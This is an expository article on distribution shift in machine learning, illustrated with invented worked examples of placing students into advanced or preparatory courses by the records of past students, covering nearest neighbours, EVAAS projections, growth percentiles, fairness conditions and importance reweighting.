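# Distribution shift in deployed machine learning, and the placing of students by the test scores of past students

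## How a system learns to place students from past students

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule for prediction from past examples instead of using one written by a programmer. The rule works on new cases only to the extent that they resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases people later use it on. When the cases differ, the system still returns a prediction in the usual form, and nothing in the output shows whether it is wrong.

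This matters, for example, when schools and colleges place students. They must decide who goes straight into an advanced course and who takes a preparatory one first, and they can base the decision on how earlier students with similar scores fared. *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (2024), from CAPR, an American research centre on college readiness, reports that around 40% of community college entrants count as academically underprepared. Many community colleges require these students to complete non-credit developmental courses before taking any college-level ones.

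Statisticians knew about the underlying problem long before machine learning had a name for it. The term "covariate shift", for one form of the problem, comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) collected the scattered work under the broader name "dataset shift", which means the same as distribution shift. In the book's closing chapter, Shimodaira recalls coming up with "covariate shift" for the paper's title, to name a special case of what statisticians already called selection bias or incomplete data.

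In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled ten datasets in which the shift arises from real use, including tissue images from a hospital outside the training data and photographs from new wildlife cameras. They also surveyed fields they had left out, including education, where they listed essay scoring and then-recent attempts to predict exam grades by algorithm. They noted that education lacked standard datasets, partly because student records are private.

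### From a student's record to a placement

A placement system learns from a table with one row for each past student. Some columns hold the features, written X, which are facts the college knew before the decision, such as a placement-test score, school grades, and the time since the student left school. Another column holds the label, written Y, which records what happened afterwards, such as whether the student passed the advanced course. The system uses these rows to estimate P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome given the features, and returns that estimate for a new student. It learns from earlier cohorts, each made up of the students who enter or sit the assessment in one year, and the college applies it to a later cohort.

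Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System had this structure, but it flagged students for help rather than assigning them to courses. The state's education department ran it from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 40 features for each middle-school student, from state test scores and family income to the size of the school. The label was whether the student graduated from high school on time. The department used fixed thresholds to sort students into risk groups by score. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk group and about 90% of students statewide. The scores did sort students by risk, but most students in the high-risk group still graduated on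 time.

The system places a student in the higher course if the student's predicted chance of success is at or above a cut-off. People choose this cut-off rather than deriving it from the data. In the colleges that CAPR's *Assessing College Readiness Using Multiple Measures* describes, researchers built an algorithm from each college's historical records. The mathematics and English faculty then chose the cut-offs after looking at projections of how many students each choice would place in college-level courses and how many would pass.

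A choice of this kind contains a judgement about two mistakes. Let *a* be the harm of putting a student into the advanced course who then fails it, and *b* the harm of keeping out a student who would have passed. For a student whose chance of passing is *p*, the higher placement carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a* and the lower one an expected harm of *pb*. If places are unlimited, the higher placement is at least as good whenever

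*p* ≥ *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A cut-off of 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A college that thought holding back a capable student was twice as bad as the other mistake would set the cut-off at one third.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A college has records of 1,000 past students, all of whom took an advanced course. The only feature it has for each student is a test score, which is low, middle or high.

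| Score | Students | Passed | Failed | Share who passed | Share of all passes | Share of all fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 90 | 210 | 30% | 15% | 52.5% |
| Middle | 400 | 240 | 160 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| High | 300 | 270 | 30 | 90% | 45% | 7.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

With one feature and three values, learning comes down to reading off the share who passed in each row. The college sets its cut-off at 50%, so middle and high scorers go into the advanced course and low scorers do not. Suppose that the next cohort is exactly like the last. Then 700 students enter the advanced course, of whom 510 pass and 190 fail, while 90 of the 300 low scorers miss a course that they would have passed. The rule misplaces 280 students in 1,000 before anything has shifted at all. (The record itself is more generous than most colleges could hope for, since a student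 whom the college keeps out of a course leaves no result in it.)

The predictions are well calibrated on these past students, meaning that predicted chances match observed pass rates. For example, 60% of the students with a predicted chance of 60% passed. Calibration alone does not make a system useful. A system that gave every student a 60% chance would match the overall pass rate, but with a cut-off of 50% it would place all 1,000 in the advanced course, where 400 would fail. Placement still depends on calibration, because the cut-off is a fixed number. If the true chance for middle scorers fell to 45% while the system still predicted 60%, the three groups would stay in the right order, but 400 students would be placed in the advanced course with a true chance below the cut-off.

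### The same-distribution assumption

What would justify using the table on students who are not in it? The usual answer is an assumption about the joint distribution P(X,Y), that is, the share of students who have each combination of features and label. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define the absence of shift as equality between the joint distribution in training and the one in use:

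P_train(X,Y) = P_use(X,Y).

This condition justifies learning from a sample. Let *f* be the prediction rule and *L* the loss, a number that grows with the error of a prediction. As *n* grows, the average loss over *n* past students, (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), approaches the expected loss on new students. A rule that does well on a large enough sample of past students will therefore do about as well on new ones.

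A larger record reduces only the error due to chance. In the example, the 60% pass rate for middle scorers is based on 400 students and has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. With 40,000 students, the standard error would fall to about a quarter of a point. But if middle scorers in the next cohort pass at a rate of 45%, the larger record only gives a more exact estimate of a rate that no longer holds. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues point out in their preface that textbook methods still assume past and future data have the same distribution.

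The ways in which the assumption can fail follow from the rules of probability. Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

Here P(X) is the mix of features among all students and P(Y) is the share with each outcome, while P(X|Y) is the mix of features among the students with a given outcome. Take the low scorers who passed, 90 students in 1,000. By the first route their share is 0.30 × 0.30, the fraction with low scores times the fraction of those who passed. By the second it is 0.60 × 0.15, the fraction who passed times the fraction of passes that came from low scorers. Both give 0.09. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves:

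- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes, so that the same features go with different outcomes.

Some authors call label shift "prior probability shift" and concept shift "concept drift", and some use the latter terms only when P(X) stays fixed. The kinds of shift also overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), so a label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too. Label shift is distinguished by the fact that P(X|Y) stays fixed.

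The appropriate factorisation depends partly on what causes what. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) pairs the first factorisation with problems in which the features cause the label, and the second with problems in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. A placement score fits neither pattern neatly, because the score and the later pass both depend on what the student knows and how the student works, and neither causes the other. There is therefore little reason to expect a new cohort to differ in only one factor. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that researchers favour covariate shift and label shift because they are intuitive and keep the calculations manageable, but that critics have found either assumption alone insufficient for common tasks.

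### Held-back students and later students

A college will want to test a system before using it. In the usual test, someone sets aside 200 of the 1,000 past students at random, trains the system on the other 800, and compares its predictions for the 200 with what those students did. A more thorough version, k-fold cross-validation, repeats this with a different group of students held back each time. Either test is good at catching a system that has merely memorised its training data.

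Neither procedure can reveal a shift. A random draw makes the held-back students a sample from the same distribution as the rest, so the test assumes that there is no shift. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this point about both procedures in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*. In the example, the held-back group will contain about 80 middle scorers, of whom about 48 passed, so the predicted 60% will look right. It will look right whether the next cohort's middle scorers pass at 60% or at 45%, because the test uses no data about them. The alternative is to train on earlier cohorts and test on a later one.

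In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) tested models that use a student's earlier answers to predict whether the student will answer the next exercise correctly. The data came from an online learning platform over five school years, 2019–20 to 2023–24, with ten samples of 50,000 completed assignments from each year. They trained each model on one sample, then tested it on the other nine from the same year and on samples from every later year. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

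SAKT-E, a neural network with some 12 million adjustable parameters, performed best on the same-year test, with an AUC of about 0.92. Four years later its AUC had fallen by about 0.17. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a 1990s design with about 2,000 parameters, began near 0.84 and lost only about 0.03, though the paper's discussion section puts the loss of every model at 0.05 or more. On either figure, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing was now ahead, and a school that had chosen by the same-year test would have picked the model whose performance fell most. AUC measures only the order of the predictions, so it could miss an error that moves a whole group across a cut-off. Log loss, which penalises predicted chances that are too high or too low, also worsened for all the models. It is less clear what had changed. The share of correct answers on the platform fell from 73% to 66% over the five years, but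 Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot describe how the distribution of responses moved.

Predicting how a student will do on the next exercise is quite different from predicting success in a course. *Exploring Student Engagement and Outcomes* (2022) studied something closer to course success. It fitted models of who passes one undergraduate module to each of three successive years and found that the models were unstable from year to year. Because the students all came from a single module, some of that instability may be due to chance rather than distribution shift.

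A test on randomly held-back records can make a system look better or worse than it will be on later data. *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction* (2026), a study of child deaths in Bangladesh, kept the 26 features, the types of model and the threshold rule the same and varied only the way of testing. This changed the apparent performance more than the choice of model did. A random split of all survey years from 2011 to 2022 made screening look more efficient than it was on later data, with 5.6 children flagged for each death found. A random split within the 2022 survey made it look less efficient, with 11.0 flagged for each death found, and understated the AUC on later data by 0.060. Because the error can go in either direction, a college cannot create a safety margin just by subtracting a few points from its test result.

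Some work on students now routinely tests models on later cohorts than those used for training. *CAPIRE* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, groups them by year of entry. It trains first on those who entered from 2004 to 2010 and tests on the 2011 and 2012 entrants, then moves the boundary forward in steps, ending with a test on the 2019 entrants. The stated reason is that a college would use the model on students who have just arrived. Having five such tests also gives some idea of how much performance varies between cohorts.

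Testing on a later cohort still covers only changes that have already reached the records, and labels take time to arrive. Duan and colleagues describe a retailer whose model was harmed by this delay. In September 2013 the American online retailer built a model to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. That outcome took a year to observe, so the training data stopped at customers who had first bought in September 2012. In October 2012 the firm had launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, far larger than any earlier offer. It then drew different customers, and large email discounts, previously associated with customers leaving, became associated with their staying. A neural network's AUC was 0.676 for customers who arrived from October 2013, down from 0.729 before the promotion. In education the wait can be much longer. The label for a Wisconsin eighth-grader was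 whether the student graduated on time, which was known only after four years of high school, so the newest complete records described students who had left middle school at least four years earlier.

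## Ways of comparing a student with past students

If a college uses a single score with three possible values, it can look up how past students with the same score did. Real records rarely allow this. Five yearly test scores with 50 possible values each make more than 300 million combinations, so most new students have no exact match in the record. Similarity placement, which places students according to the outcomes of past students with similar scores, therefore needs a rule for who counts as similar. Nearest neighbours, regression projection and student growth percentiles use different rules, and each produces different errors when a new cohort differs from the old one.

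### Nearest neighbours

This method needs a table of past students with their scores and outcomes, a measure of the distance between two score records, and a number *k*. The computer works out the distance from the new student to every past student, picks the *k* closest and averages their outcomes. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average is the share of those *k* students who passed. A common measure is Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points on a graph. For a maths score *m* and a reading score *r* it is

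*d* = √((*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²).

Suppose that a new student has scored 60 in maths and 70 in reading, that *k* is 5, and that the record holds these seven invented students:

| Past student | Maths | Reading | Distance | Distance with reading gaps halved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 74 | 5 | 3.6 | Passed |
| B | 60 | 64 | 6 | 3.0 | Failed |
| C | 66 | 78 | 10 | 7.2 | Passed |
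| D | 55 | 82 | 13 | 7.8 | Failed |
| E | 69 | 82 | 15 | 10.8 | Passed |
| F | 52 | 85 | 17 | 11.0 | Failed |
| G | 60 | 90 | 20 | 10.0 | Failed |

The five past students closest to the new student are A to E. Three of them passed, so the new student's predicted chance of passing is 60%. This is above the 50% cut-off, so the student enters the advanced course.

Suppose reading scores are spread twice as widely as maths scores. Statisticians often divide each test's scores by their standard deviation so that the more widely spread test does not dominate the distance. Here that halves the reading gaps relative to the maths gaps. Student G, who has the same maths score as the newcomer, becomes a closer neighbour than student E. The predicted chance falls to 40%, so the newcomer takes the preparatory course, although no test result or past outcome has changed.

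The distance leaves out anything not in its formula, such as the school or the years since the student last took maths. A neighbour ten points above the newcomer also counts the same as one ten points below. In the example, the three who passed all had higher scores than the newcomer on both tests, so even the 60% may be too high.

With *k* = 5 and a true chance of 60%, the standard error of the estimate is about 22 percentage points. Raising *k* to 50 cuts it to about 7, but the extra neighbours are less like the student. The method still gives an estimate when few past students are close. A student with 20 in maths and 30 in reading would get a 40% chance from the seven records above, though the closest of them is more than 50 points away. A college can at least print that distance beside the prediction as a warning.

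This method uses the table of past students directly as its model. If nobody updates the table, the reference cohort stays fixed. If the college adds each new cohort but never deletes old ones, recent students make up a shrinking share of the possible neighbours.

In *Multi-Method Analysis of Mathematics Placement Assessments*, Allagan, Singleton and colleagues (2025) applied Euclidean distance to the answers of 198 students on a 40-question university placement test. They used it to cluster students into groups with similar answers, rather than to find neighbours. The students fell into two groups divided at a score of about 42.5%, while the university sent everyone at or below 55% to College Algebra, the lowest of three courses. Allagan and colleagues suggest that the university may be placing too many students too low. The clusters can't show whether it is, because they include no data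 on who later passed a course. The study's best prediction model was 97.5% accurate, but it predicted a category that the university computes from the same 40 answers, not whether students later passed.

### Regression projection

EVAAS, the Education Value-Added Assessment System, is a product of the American software company SAS. It mainly estimates how much progress groups of students make, but it also projects how individual students will do on future tests. SAS's *Reporting FAQs*, written for schools in Michigan, describe a projection as based on the student's earlier scores and on how students "with a similar testing history in a previous cohort" performed. The software fits a single equation to the whole earlier cohort rather than searching for similar students one by one.

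SAS's *VVAAS Statistical Models and Business Rules*, the technical account of the system's Virginia version, sets out the equation. Without its error term, a student's expected score is

*ŷ* = *μ*_y + *β*₁(*x*₁ − *μ*₁) + *β*₂(*x*₂ − *μ*₂) + …

The *x* terms are the student's past scores, and the *μ* terms are the earlier cohort's means on the future test and on each past test. Each slope *β* is the rise in the expected score for one more point on a past test, with the other scores held fixed. The full model also has a term for the school's effect. Since nobody knows which school the student will attend, SAS usually sets this term to zero, which assumes an "average schooling experience".

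To turn the expected score into a chance of reaching a benchmark *b*, the software places a normal curve around *ŷ* and takes the area above *b*:

P(score ≥ *b*) = Φ((*ŷ* − *b*) / SE).

Here SE is the standard error of the projection, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an invented example, a cohort has means of 240 and 245 on two past tests and 250 on the algebra test, and the slopes are 0.4 and 0.5. A new student scored 250 and 265 on the two past tests, so the expected algebra score is 250 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 264. If the pass mark is 258 and the standard error is 12, the expected score is half a standard error above the mark, and the chance of passing is 69%.

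Past students affect this figure only through the means, the slopes and the standard error. If the earlier cohort had averaged 251 on the algebra test instead of 250, with all else the same, the same student's chance would be 72%. That one-point difference in other students' average would reverse the decision of a district with a 70% cut-off.

In this method, two students are similar if their past scores give the same weighted total. A student who scored 275 and then 245 fell from 35 points above the mean to the mean, while the student in the example rose from 10 points above the mean to 20, but both have an expected score of 264. If students whose scores are falling do worse in algebra than students whose scores are rising, by more than the slopes allow for, the equation will overrate the first group and underrate the second.

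Students also differ in which tests they have taken. *EVAAS UT Methodology Overview*, on the Utah version, explains that the software estimates one covariance matrix for all the tests and then separates the future test from the past ones. In the standard solution, the slopes are *β* = *C*_xx⁻¹*c*_xy, where *C*_xx holds the variances and covariances of the past tests the student took and *c*_xy their covariances with the future test. Two classmates who are missing different past scores therefore get different slopes. In Virginia, SAS makes no projection for a student with fewer than two past scores, because measurement error in a single score could bias the result.

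SAS's *Topics in Value-Added Modeling* defends leaving out social and demographic facts, citing a 2004 study by a team from SAS and Vanderbilt University which found that such facts "add little information" beyond the relationships among test scores. That argument concerns estimates of how much teachers and schools contribute to growth, where errors about individual students can partly cancel out across a class. They can't cancel out this way in a placement decision, because it applies to one student.

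Where past students are scarce, the equation extends the same straight line. A standard error can reflect the extra uncertainty in the slopes there, but it does not show whether the line should have bent. A small cohort also makes the slopes unreliable. In a 1988 report on predicting first-year college grades, ACT, an American testing organisation, noted that equations fitted to a single college sometimes had negative weights, so that a higher score lowered the predicted grade. They could also predict poorly for students outside the original sample. Both problems were worse with smaller samples. ACT studied a remedy that uses data from several colleges to fit each one's equation. This makes the slopes steadier, but what counts as normal at one college then depends partly on students at others.

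SAS normally updates the reference cohort to the students who most recently took the test being predicted. For its 2021–22 reports in Virginia, it instead used the 2019 cohort, because that cohort showed a typical pre-pandemic relationship among scores. Those projections therefore assumed that the pandemic had not changed how earlier scores relate to later ones. A newer cohort could have built a temporary disruption into later predictions.

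### How schools have used projected chances

Education Week's *Student Projections* (2002) printed an early example, a SAS chart projecting one Tennessee child's chance of passing the state's Algebra 1 test, which Tennessee required for graduation. The child's maths scores between grades 2 and 6 had ranged from the 57th percentile down to the 6th, and the projected chance of passing was 21.5%. The caption said the child appeared unlikely to pass without additional help.

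Wake County in North Carolina uses EVAAS to place students. Its *Middle School Mathematics Placement Guidelines 2025-2026* let students about to enter sixth grade take the advanced course, Math 6 Plus, if EVAAS gives them at least a 70% chance of reaching Level 4 or higher on the test for Math 1, the first high-school maths course. A student with a lower projection can still qualify with a Level 4 or 5 on the latest state maths test, and state law requires advanced placement for those at Level 5. A parent or teacher can also request a higher placement, subject to the principal's approval.

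The 70% refers to a test that the student will take three courses later, normally at the end of eighth grade, not to success in Math 6 Plus. As with Wisconsin's graduation records, waiting for the outcome also means that the comparison group comes from earlier years. Even those who took Math 1 as early as eighth grade had left fifth grade three years before the test.

*Problems in Education*, an anonymous post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed relying much more heavily on prediction. The author's firm and its allies wanted the government to make schools enter each student's scores from the past five years into a model that would estimate the student's chance of success in the advanced classes. Schools would fill those classes in order of estimated chance, highest first, until they ran out of teachers. The author later withdrew the post for a rewrite. The proposal survives in passages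 that readers quoted, which give neither a formula nor results. Several readers doubted parts of the author's wider account of school administration, and one gave a 30% chance that some of it was inaccurate and an attempt at trolling.

Filling classes from the top removes the fixed cut-off. Whether a student with a 60% chance gets in then depends on how many classmates have a higher chance and how many places there are. A former teacher at a struggling city school replied that its advanced classes already held the top scorers, yet few of the tenth-graders in them could read even at an eighth-grade level. A better ranking would have changed little there. Shortages of places are common enough to matter elsewhere. In a 2016 survey by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), 22% of school districts said enrolment capacity affected maths placement. Most districts also looked beyond test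 scores, with 91% using maths grades and 87% using teachers' recommendations.

### Student growth percentiles

A growth percentile compares a student's latest score with the latest scores of students who had similar earlier scores. A student at the 70th percentile has done better than 70% of that group. *Norm- and Criterion-Referenced Student Growth* (Betebenner, 2009) introduced the measure as a way to describe growth using states' annual test results. Many American states now use it to rate schools.

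The calculation uses quantile regression, which estimates, for each history of past scores, the current score below which a chosen share of students fall. Ordinary regression estimates the average current score instead. To find the 70th-percentile line, the computer assigns a penalty of 0.7 for every point by which a student's score lies above the line and 0.3 for every point by which it lies below, then finds the line with the lowest total penalty. Let *F* be the share of students below the line. Raising the line slightly reduces the penalties for students above it in proportion to 0.7(1 − *F*) and increases the penalties for students below it in proportion to 0.3*F*. These changes balance when *F* = 0.7, so 70% of students fall below the line.

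The Illinois State Board of Education's *Composite Growth* describes fitting 99 percentile lines to statewide data and giving each student the number of the nearest line. Suppose that, for students who scored 240 last year, the 60th-percentile line is at 249 this year and the 70th is at 253. A student who went from 240 to 253 then has a growth percentile of 70.

This number describes a past year and leaves out the level the student has reached. A weak student and a strong one can both have a percentile of 70 but very different chances in an advanced course. A college can use the lines for placement if it fits them to scores on the later test and finds which line the pass mark falls on. If the pass mark falls on the 65th-percentile line for students with a certain history, 35% of the reference students with that history reached it, so a new student with the same history has a predicted 35%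 chance of passing.

Illinois defines "academically similar" students as those with the same grade, subject and type of assessment and with similar scores in up to two earlier years. It does not match them by school, course or demographic group, so two students with the same scores are peers even if only one has had a qualified maths teacher. A student with an unusual score history may have few real peers. Locating a 99th percentile directly takes about a hundred students with nearly the same history. Where such students are scarce, the percentile lines depend on the shape fitted to everyone else. Lines fitted separately can cross there, which puts the 60th percentile below the 50th.

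The choice of reference cohort is explicit in this method. *Comparison of 2019 Cohort and Baseline Student Growth Percentiles* (Shear, 2020) describes two options for Colorado. A cohort-referenced percentile compares students with others in the same year, and a baseline-referenced one compares them with a fixed earlier group. Under cohort referencing, two students with identical third- and fourth-grade scores can get different percentiles if they took the tests a year apart. The statewide median is also 50 every year by construction, so it would not move if a new curriculum improved every fourth-grader's results. A fixed baseline would show the improvement, though Shear questions whether students taught under an old curriculum are the right comparison for those taught under a new one.

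A baseline also needs scores that keep the same meaning from year to year, and it can become a poor comparison even when the test stays the same. In 2018, about 10,000 of Colorado's 60,000 eighth-graders took subject-specific maths tests instead of the general one, and the state left them out of its growth calculations. In 2019, every eighth-grader had to take the general test. Shear points out that a baseline built on earlier years would have compared all eighth-graders with a group that excluded the students who chose other tests.

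The choice of comparison group can change a published result. ISBE's *Understanding Student Growth* (2025) gives the example of a school whose English results average 62.1 against the current cohort and 65.6 against the 2019 baseline. Illinois's newer composite measure, which combines English and maths, has separate thresholds for the two versions. If the school's averages were composite scores, the 62.1 would earn the top rating, "exemplary", while the 65.6 would fall just short.

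### Treating similar students similarly

Comparing students with similar predecessors can sound fair in itself, since it seems to treat like cases alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned that idea into a mathematical condition. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the distance between two people for the decision at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for the greatest. Let *M*(*x*) be the chances of each outcome that a decision rule gives to person *x*. The rule is fair in their sense if, for every pair of people,

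*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of chances are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With only two placements, one version of *D* is simply the difference between the two students' chances of getting the higher one. If their distance is 0.1, those chances may differ by at most ten percentage points.

A fixed cut-off can break this condition. With a cut-off of 70%, a student with a predicted 69% chance of success is certain to get the lower placement, and one with a 70% chance is certain to get the higher. Their treatment differs by 1, the maximum, so the rule breaks the condition unless *d* also puts them as far apart as possible. A lottery can satisfy the condition. If *d* is the difference in predicted chances, a college could make each student's chance of the higher placement equal to their predicted chance of success.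 Treating all students identically also satisfies the condition, whatever the distances are, so Dwork and colleagues have the computer search for the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it.

How strict the condition is depends on *d*. If every pair of different students is at distance 1, any rule satisfies the condition, even one that places students by surname, while if every pair is at distance 0, only identical treatment does. Between these extremes, somebody has to decide which differences matter and by how much. In the nearest-neighbour example, student E was closer to the newcomer than student G on the raw scores, but G was closer after rescaling. The condition doesn't determine which measure is right. Dwork and colleagues describe their method as "agnostic" about the correctness of the measure, and say that justifying its availability is one of the most challenging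 aspects of their approach.

Dwork and colleagues propose that the measure of similarity be public and open to continual revision, perhaps imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. Where true similarity is unknown, the measure would have to be society's best approximation. They think machine learning could partly build such a measure for people within the same group, but that comparisons between groups may need human insight. Their example of an existing measure is AALIM, a cardiology project that helps doctors diagnose patients by showing what other doctors concluded about similar past patients. AALIM has the same structure as similarity placement. It aims to give similar patients similar treatment, but Dwork and colleagues say it does not yet supply the distance measure they need.

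If a college learned *d* from past outcomes, distribution shift would affect the fairness condition too. In the earlier example of 1,000 students, middle scorers passed at a rate of 60% and low scorers at 30%. If *d* is the difference in pass rates, the distance between the groups is 0.30, and their chances of the higher placement may differ by up to 30 percentage points. If middle scorers in the next cohort pass at only 45% and low scorers still at 30%, the distance should be 0.15. A college that kept the old measure could still let the groups' chances differ by 30 points, twice what the new pass rates allow, and a check against the old measure would not reveal the problem.

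## When the mix of students changes (covariate shift)

Statisticians call a feature a covariate. Under covariate shift, the mix of students' scores changes, but P(Y|X), the pass rate at each score, stays the same. This could happen when a college starts recruiting in a new district or lowers its minimum entry score. In 2019, Colorado changed who took its general maths test, which also altered the mix.

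P(Y|X) stays the same if entry to the cohort depends only on the features. Let *S* = 1 mean that a student enters. The condition is then

P(Y|X, *S* = 1) = P(Y|X).

A minimum score satisfies this condition because two applicants with the same score are either both admitted or both rejected, whether or not they would pass. Admission by teachers' recommendation may not satisfy it, because teachers know things about students that the score doesn't measure, so recommended students may pass more often than others with the same score. If they do, and the college starts admitting more students by recommendation, the pass rate at each score rises, which is a concept shift.

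### When a new mix does harm

Suppose that the college in the earlier example gets a weaker cohort of 1,000, with unchanged pass rates:

| Score | Pass rate | Past students | New students | New ÷ past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 300 | 500 | 1.67 |
| Middle | 60% | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |
| High | 90% | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |

If everyone took the advanced course, 51% would now pass instead of 60%. But a system that predicts 30%, 60% and 90% for the three scores is still accurate for each score. With a 50% cut-off, it places 500 students in the advanced course, down from 700, and 140 of them fail. It misplaces 290 students in total, up from 280. The college needs more preparatory classes but doesn't need to change its placement rule.

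Accuracy, the share of pass-or-fail predictions that turn out right, can fall much further even when every predicted chance is correct. If a cohort contained only middle scorers, the system would predict a pass for everyone and be right 60% of the time, down from 72% on the past students. A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system's pass rates are wrong.

A change in the mix of students does harm when the model is too coarse. If the system groups low and middle scorers together, and 330 of the 700 past students in this group passed, it predicts a 47.1% chance of passing for each of them. That is about 17 points too high for the low scorers and 13 too low for the middle scorers, but in the old mix these errors cancelled out. The new group has 500 low scorers, of whom 150 would pass, and 300 middle scorers, of whom 180 would pass. That makes 330 passes out of 800, or 41.25%,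 but the system predicts about 377, which is 47 too many. With a cut-off of 50%, this error changes nobody's placement. With a cut-off of 45%, all 800 students would enter the advanced course, although the group's true pass rate is below the cut-off.

Nearest neighbours can average different groups together in the same way where past students are scarce. Another invented record of 1,000 students has the same pass rates but only 10 low scorers, with 590 middle and 400 high scorers. If *k* is 50, a low scorer's neighbours are the 10 low scorers and 40 of the middle scorers. About 27 of these 50 passed, so the predicted chance is 54% instead of 30%. This mistake puts 10 students in the advanced course if the new cohort is like the past one, but if the cohort has 500 low scorers, all 500 are put there and about 350 fail.

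### Reweighting the past students

The college can correct the lumped prediction before any of the new students have taken the course, because it already has their scores. The method is to count each past student more or less heavily until the old record has the new mix. Let *g*(X,Y) be any quantity the college wants to average over the new cohort, such as the loss or the number of passes. Under covariate shift,

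E_use[*g*(X,Y)] = Σ *g*(*x*,*y*) P_use(*x*) P(*y*|*x*).

Multiplying and dividing each term by P_train(*x*) gives

Σ *g*(*x*,*y*) [P_use(*x*) / P_train(*x*)] P_train(*x*) P(*y*|*x*) = E_train[*w*(X) *g*(X,Y)],

where *w*(*x*) = P_use(*x*) / P_train(*x*) is called the importance weight. An average over new students thus becomes a weighted average over past ones. The last column of the table gives the weights, since the two cohorts are the same size. In the lumped group the weighted number of passes is 90 × 1.67 + 240 × 0.75 = 330, and the weighted number of students is 300 × 1.67 + 400 × 0.75 = 800. The weighted pass rate is 41.25%, exactly the true rate.

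With many features, exact matches are too rare for counting to work. A common substitute is to train a second model to tell old records from new ones. If its training data has equal numbers of each, the weight is the odds that a record with those features is new, P(new|*x*) / P(old|*x*). Among low scorers in the example, there are 500 new records for every 300 old ones, so the odds are again 1.67.

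Weights also help when a model has the wrong form. Suppose the true pass rates were 20%, 60% and 70%, and the software could fit only a straight line through the three scores. A least-squares fit to the past students predicts 26%, 51% and 76%, and a refit with the weights predicts about 23%, 50% and 77%. The prediction for low scorers improves because there are now more of them, and the prediction for high scorers gets slightly worse. The line is still straight, so the weights only move its errors towards the less common students. Shimodaira (2000) proved more generally that, for large samples, weighting by this ratio is best when the model has the wrong form, but ordinary unweighted fitting is better when the form is right.

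Unweighted fitting wins in that case because weights waste data. If each outcome has variance *σ*², a plain average of *n* outcomes has variance *σ*²/*n*, and a weighted one has variance *σ*² Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)². Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

This is the number of equally weighted students who would give an equally precise estimate. In the example it is 1,000² / 1,191.7, or about 839 of the 1,000. Weighting removes a six-point error with only a modest loss of precision, equivalent to having 161 fewer students.

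The effective sample size falls steeply as the old and new mixes move apart. In the record with only 10 low scorers, each would need a weight of 50 for the group to represent half of the new cohort, and the effective sample size would be about 40. If one more of those 10 had passed, the estimated pass rate for the whole new cohort would rise by five percentage points.

### Students unlike any in the record

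If the record held no low scorers, their weight would be 0.5 / 0, which is undefined. The college could still weight the middle and high scorers, but the result would describe only the half of the new cohort with middle or high scores. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, or a mismatch of supports. The support of a distribution is the range of cases that can occur in it.

Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that P(Y|X) is undefined, rather than just unknown, where the old distribution has no cases, because any value is consistent with that distribution. If the records include no low scorers, a past pass rate of 5% for them fits the records as well as one of 95%, so there is no definite answer to whether P(Y|X) has changed for these students. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023) face the same limit in *Learning under random distributional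 shifts*, where they work on predictions about asylum seekers and children in early education. They let the mix of people change in any way from one cohort to the next, provided the range of features stays the same.

Overlap can fail even when each of a new student's scores, taken alone, is similar to those of past students. A college may have taught many students with high maths scores and many with low reading scores, but none with both. Such gaps become more common as the number of features grows.

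Chen and Xia propose a measure of concept shift that remains defined in this situation. It pairs old cases with new ones, keeping the distances between them small, and compares the outcomes within each pair. This requires outcomes from the new cohort, which a college doesn't have when it places students. The measure can also count the effect of a change in the mix of students as concept shift. If new low scorers are paired with past middle scorers, the difference between their pass rates, 30% and 60%, counts as concept shift even if low scorers everywhere have always passed at 30%.

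### A bound on the error

Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in papers from 2006 and 2010, asked how badly a rule learned from one distribution can do on another. Let *h* be a rule that predicts pass or fail, chosen from some class of possible rules, and let err be its share of wrong predictions. Their bound is

err_use(*h*) ≤ err_train(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

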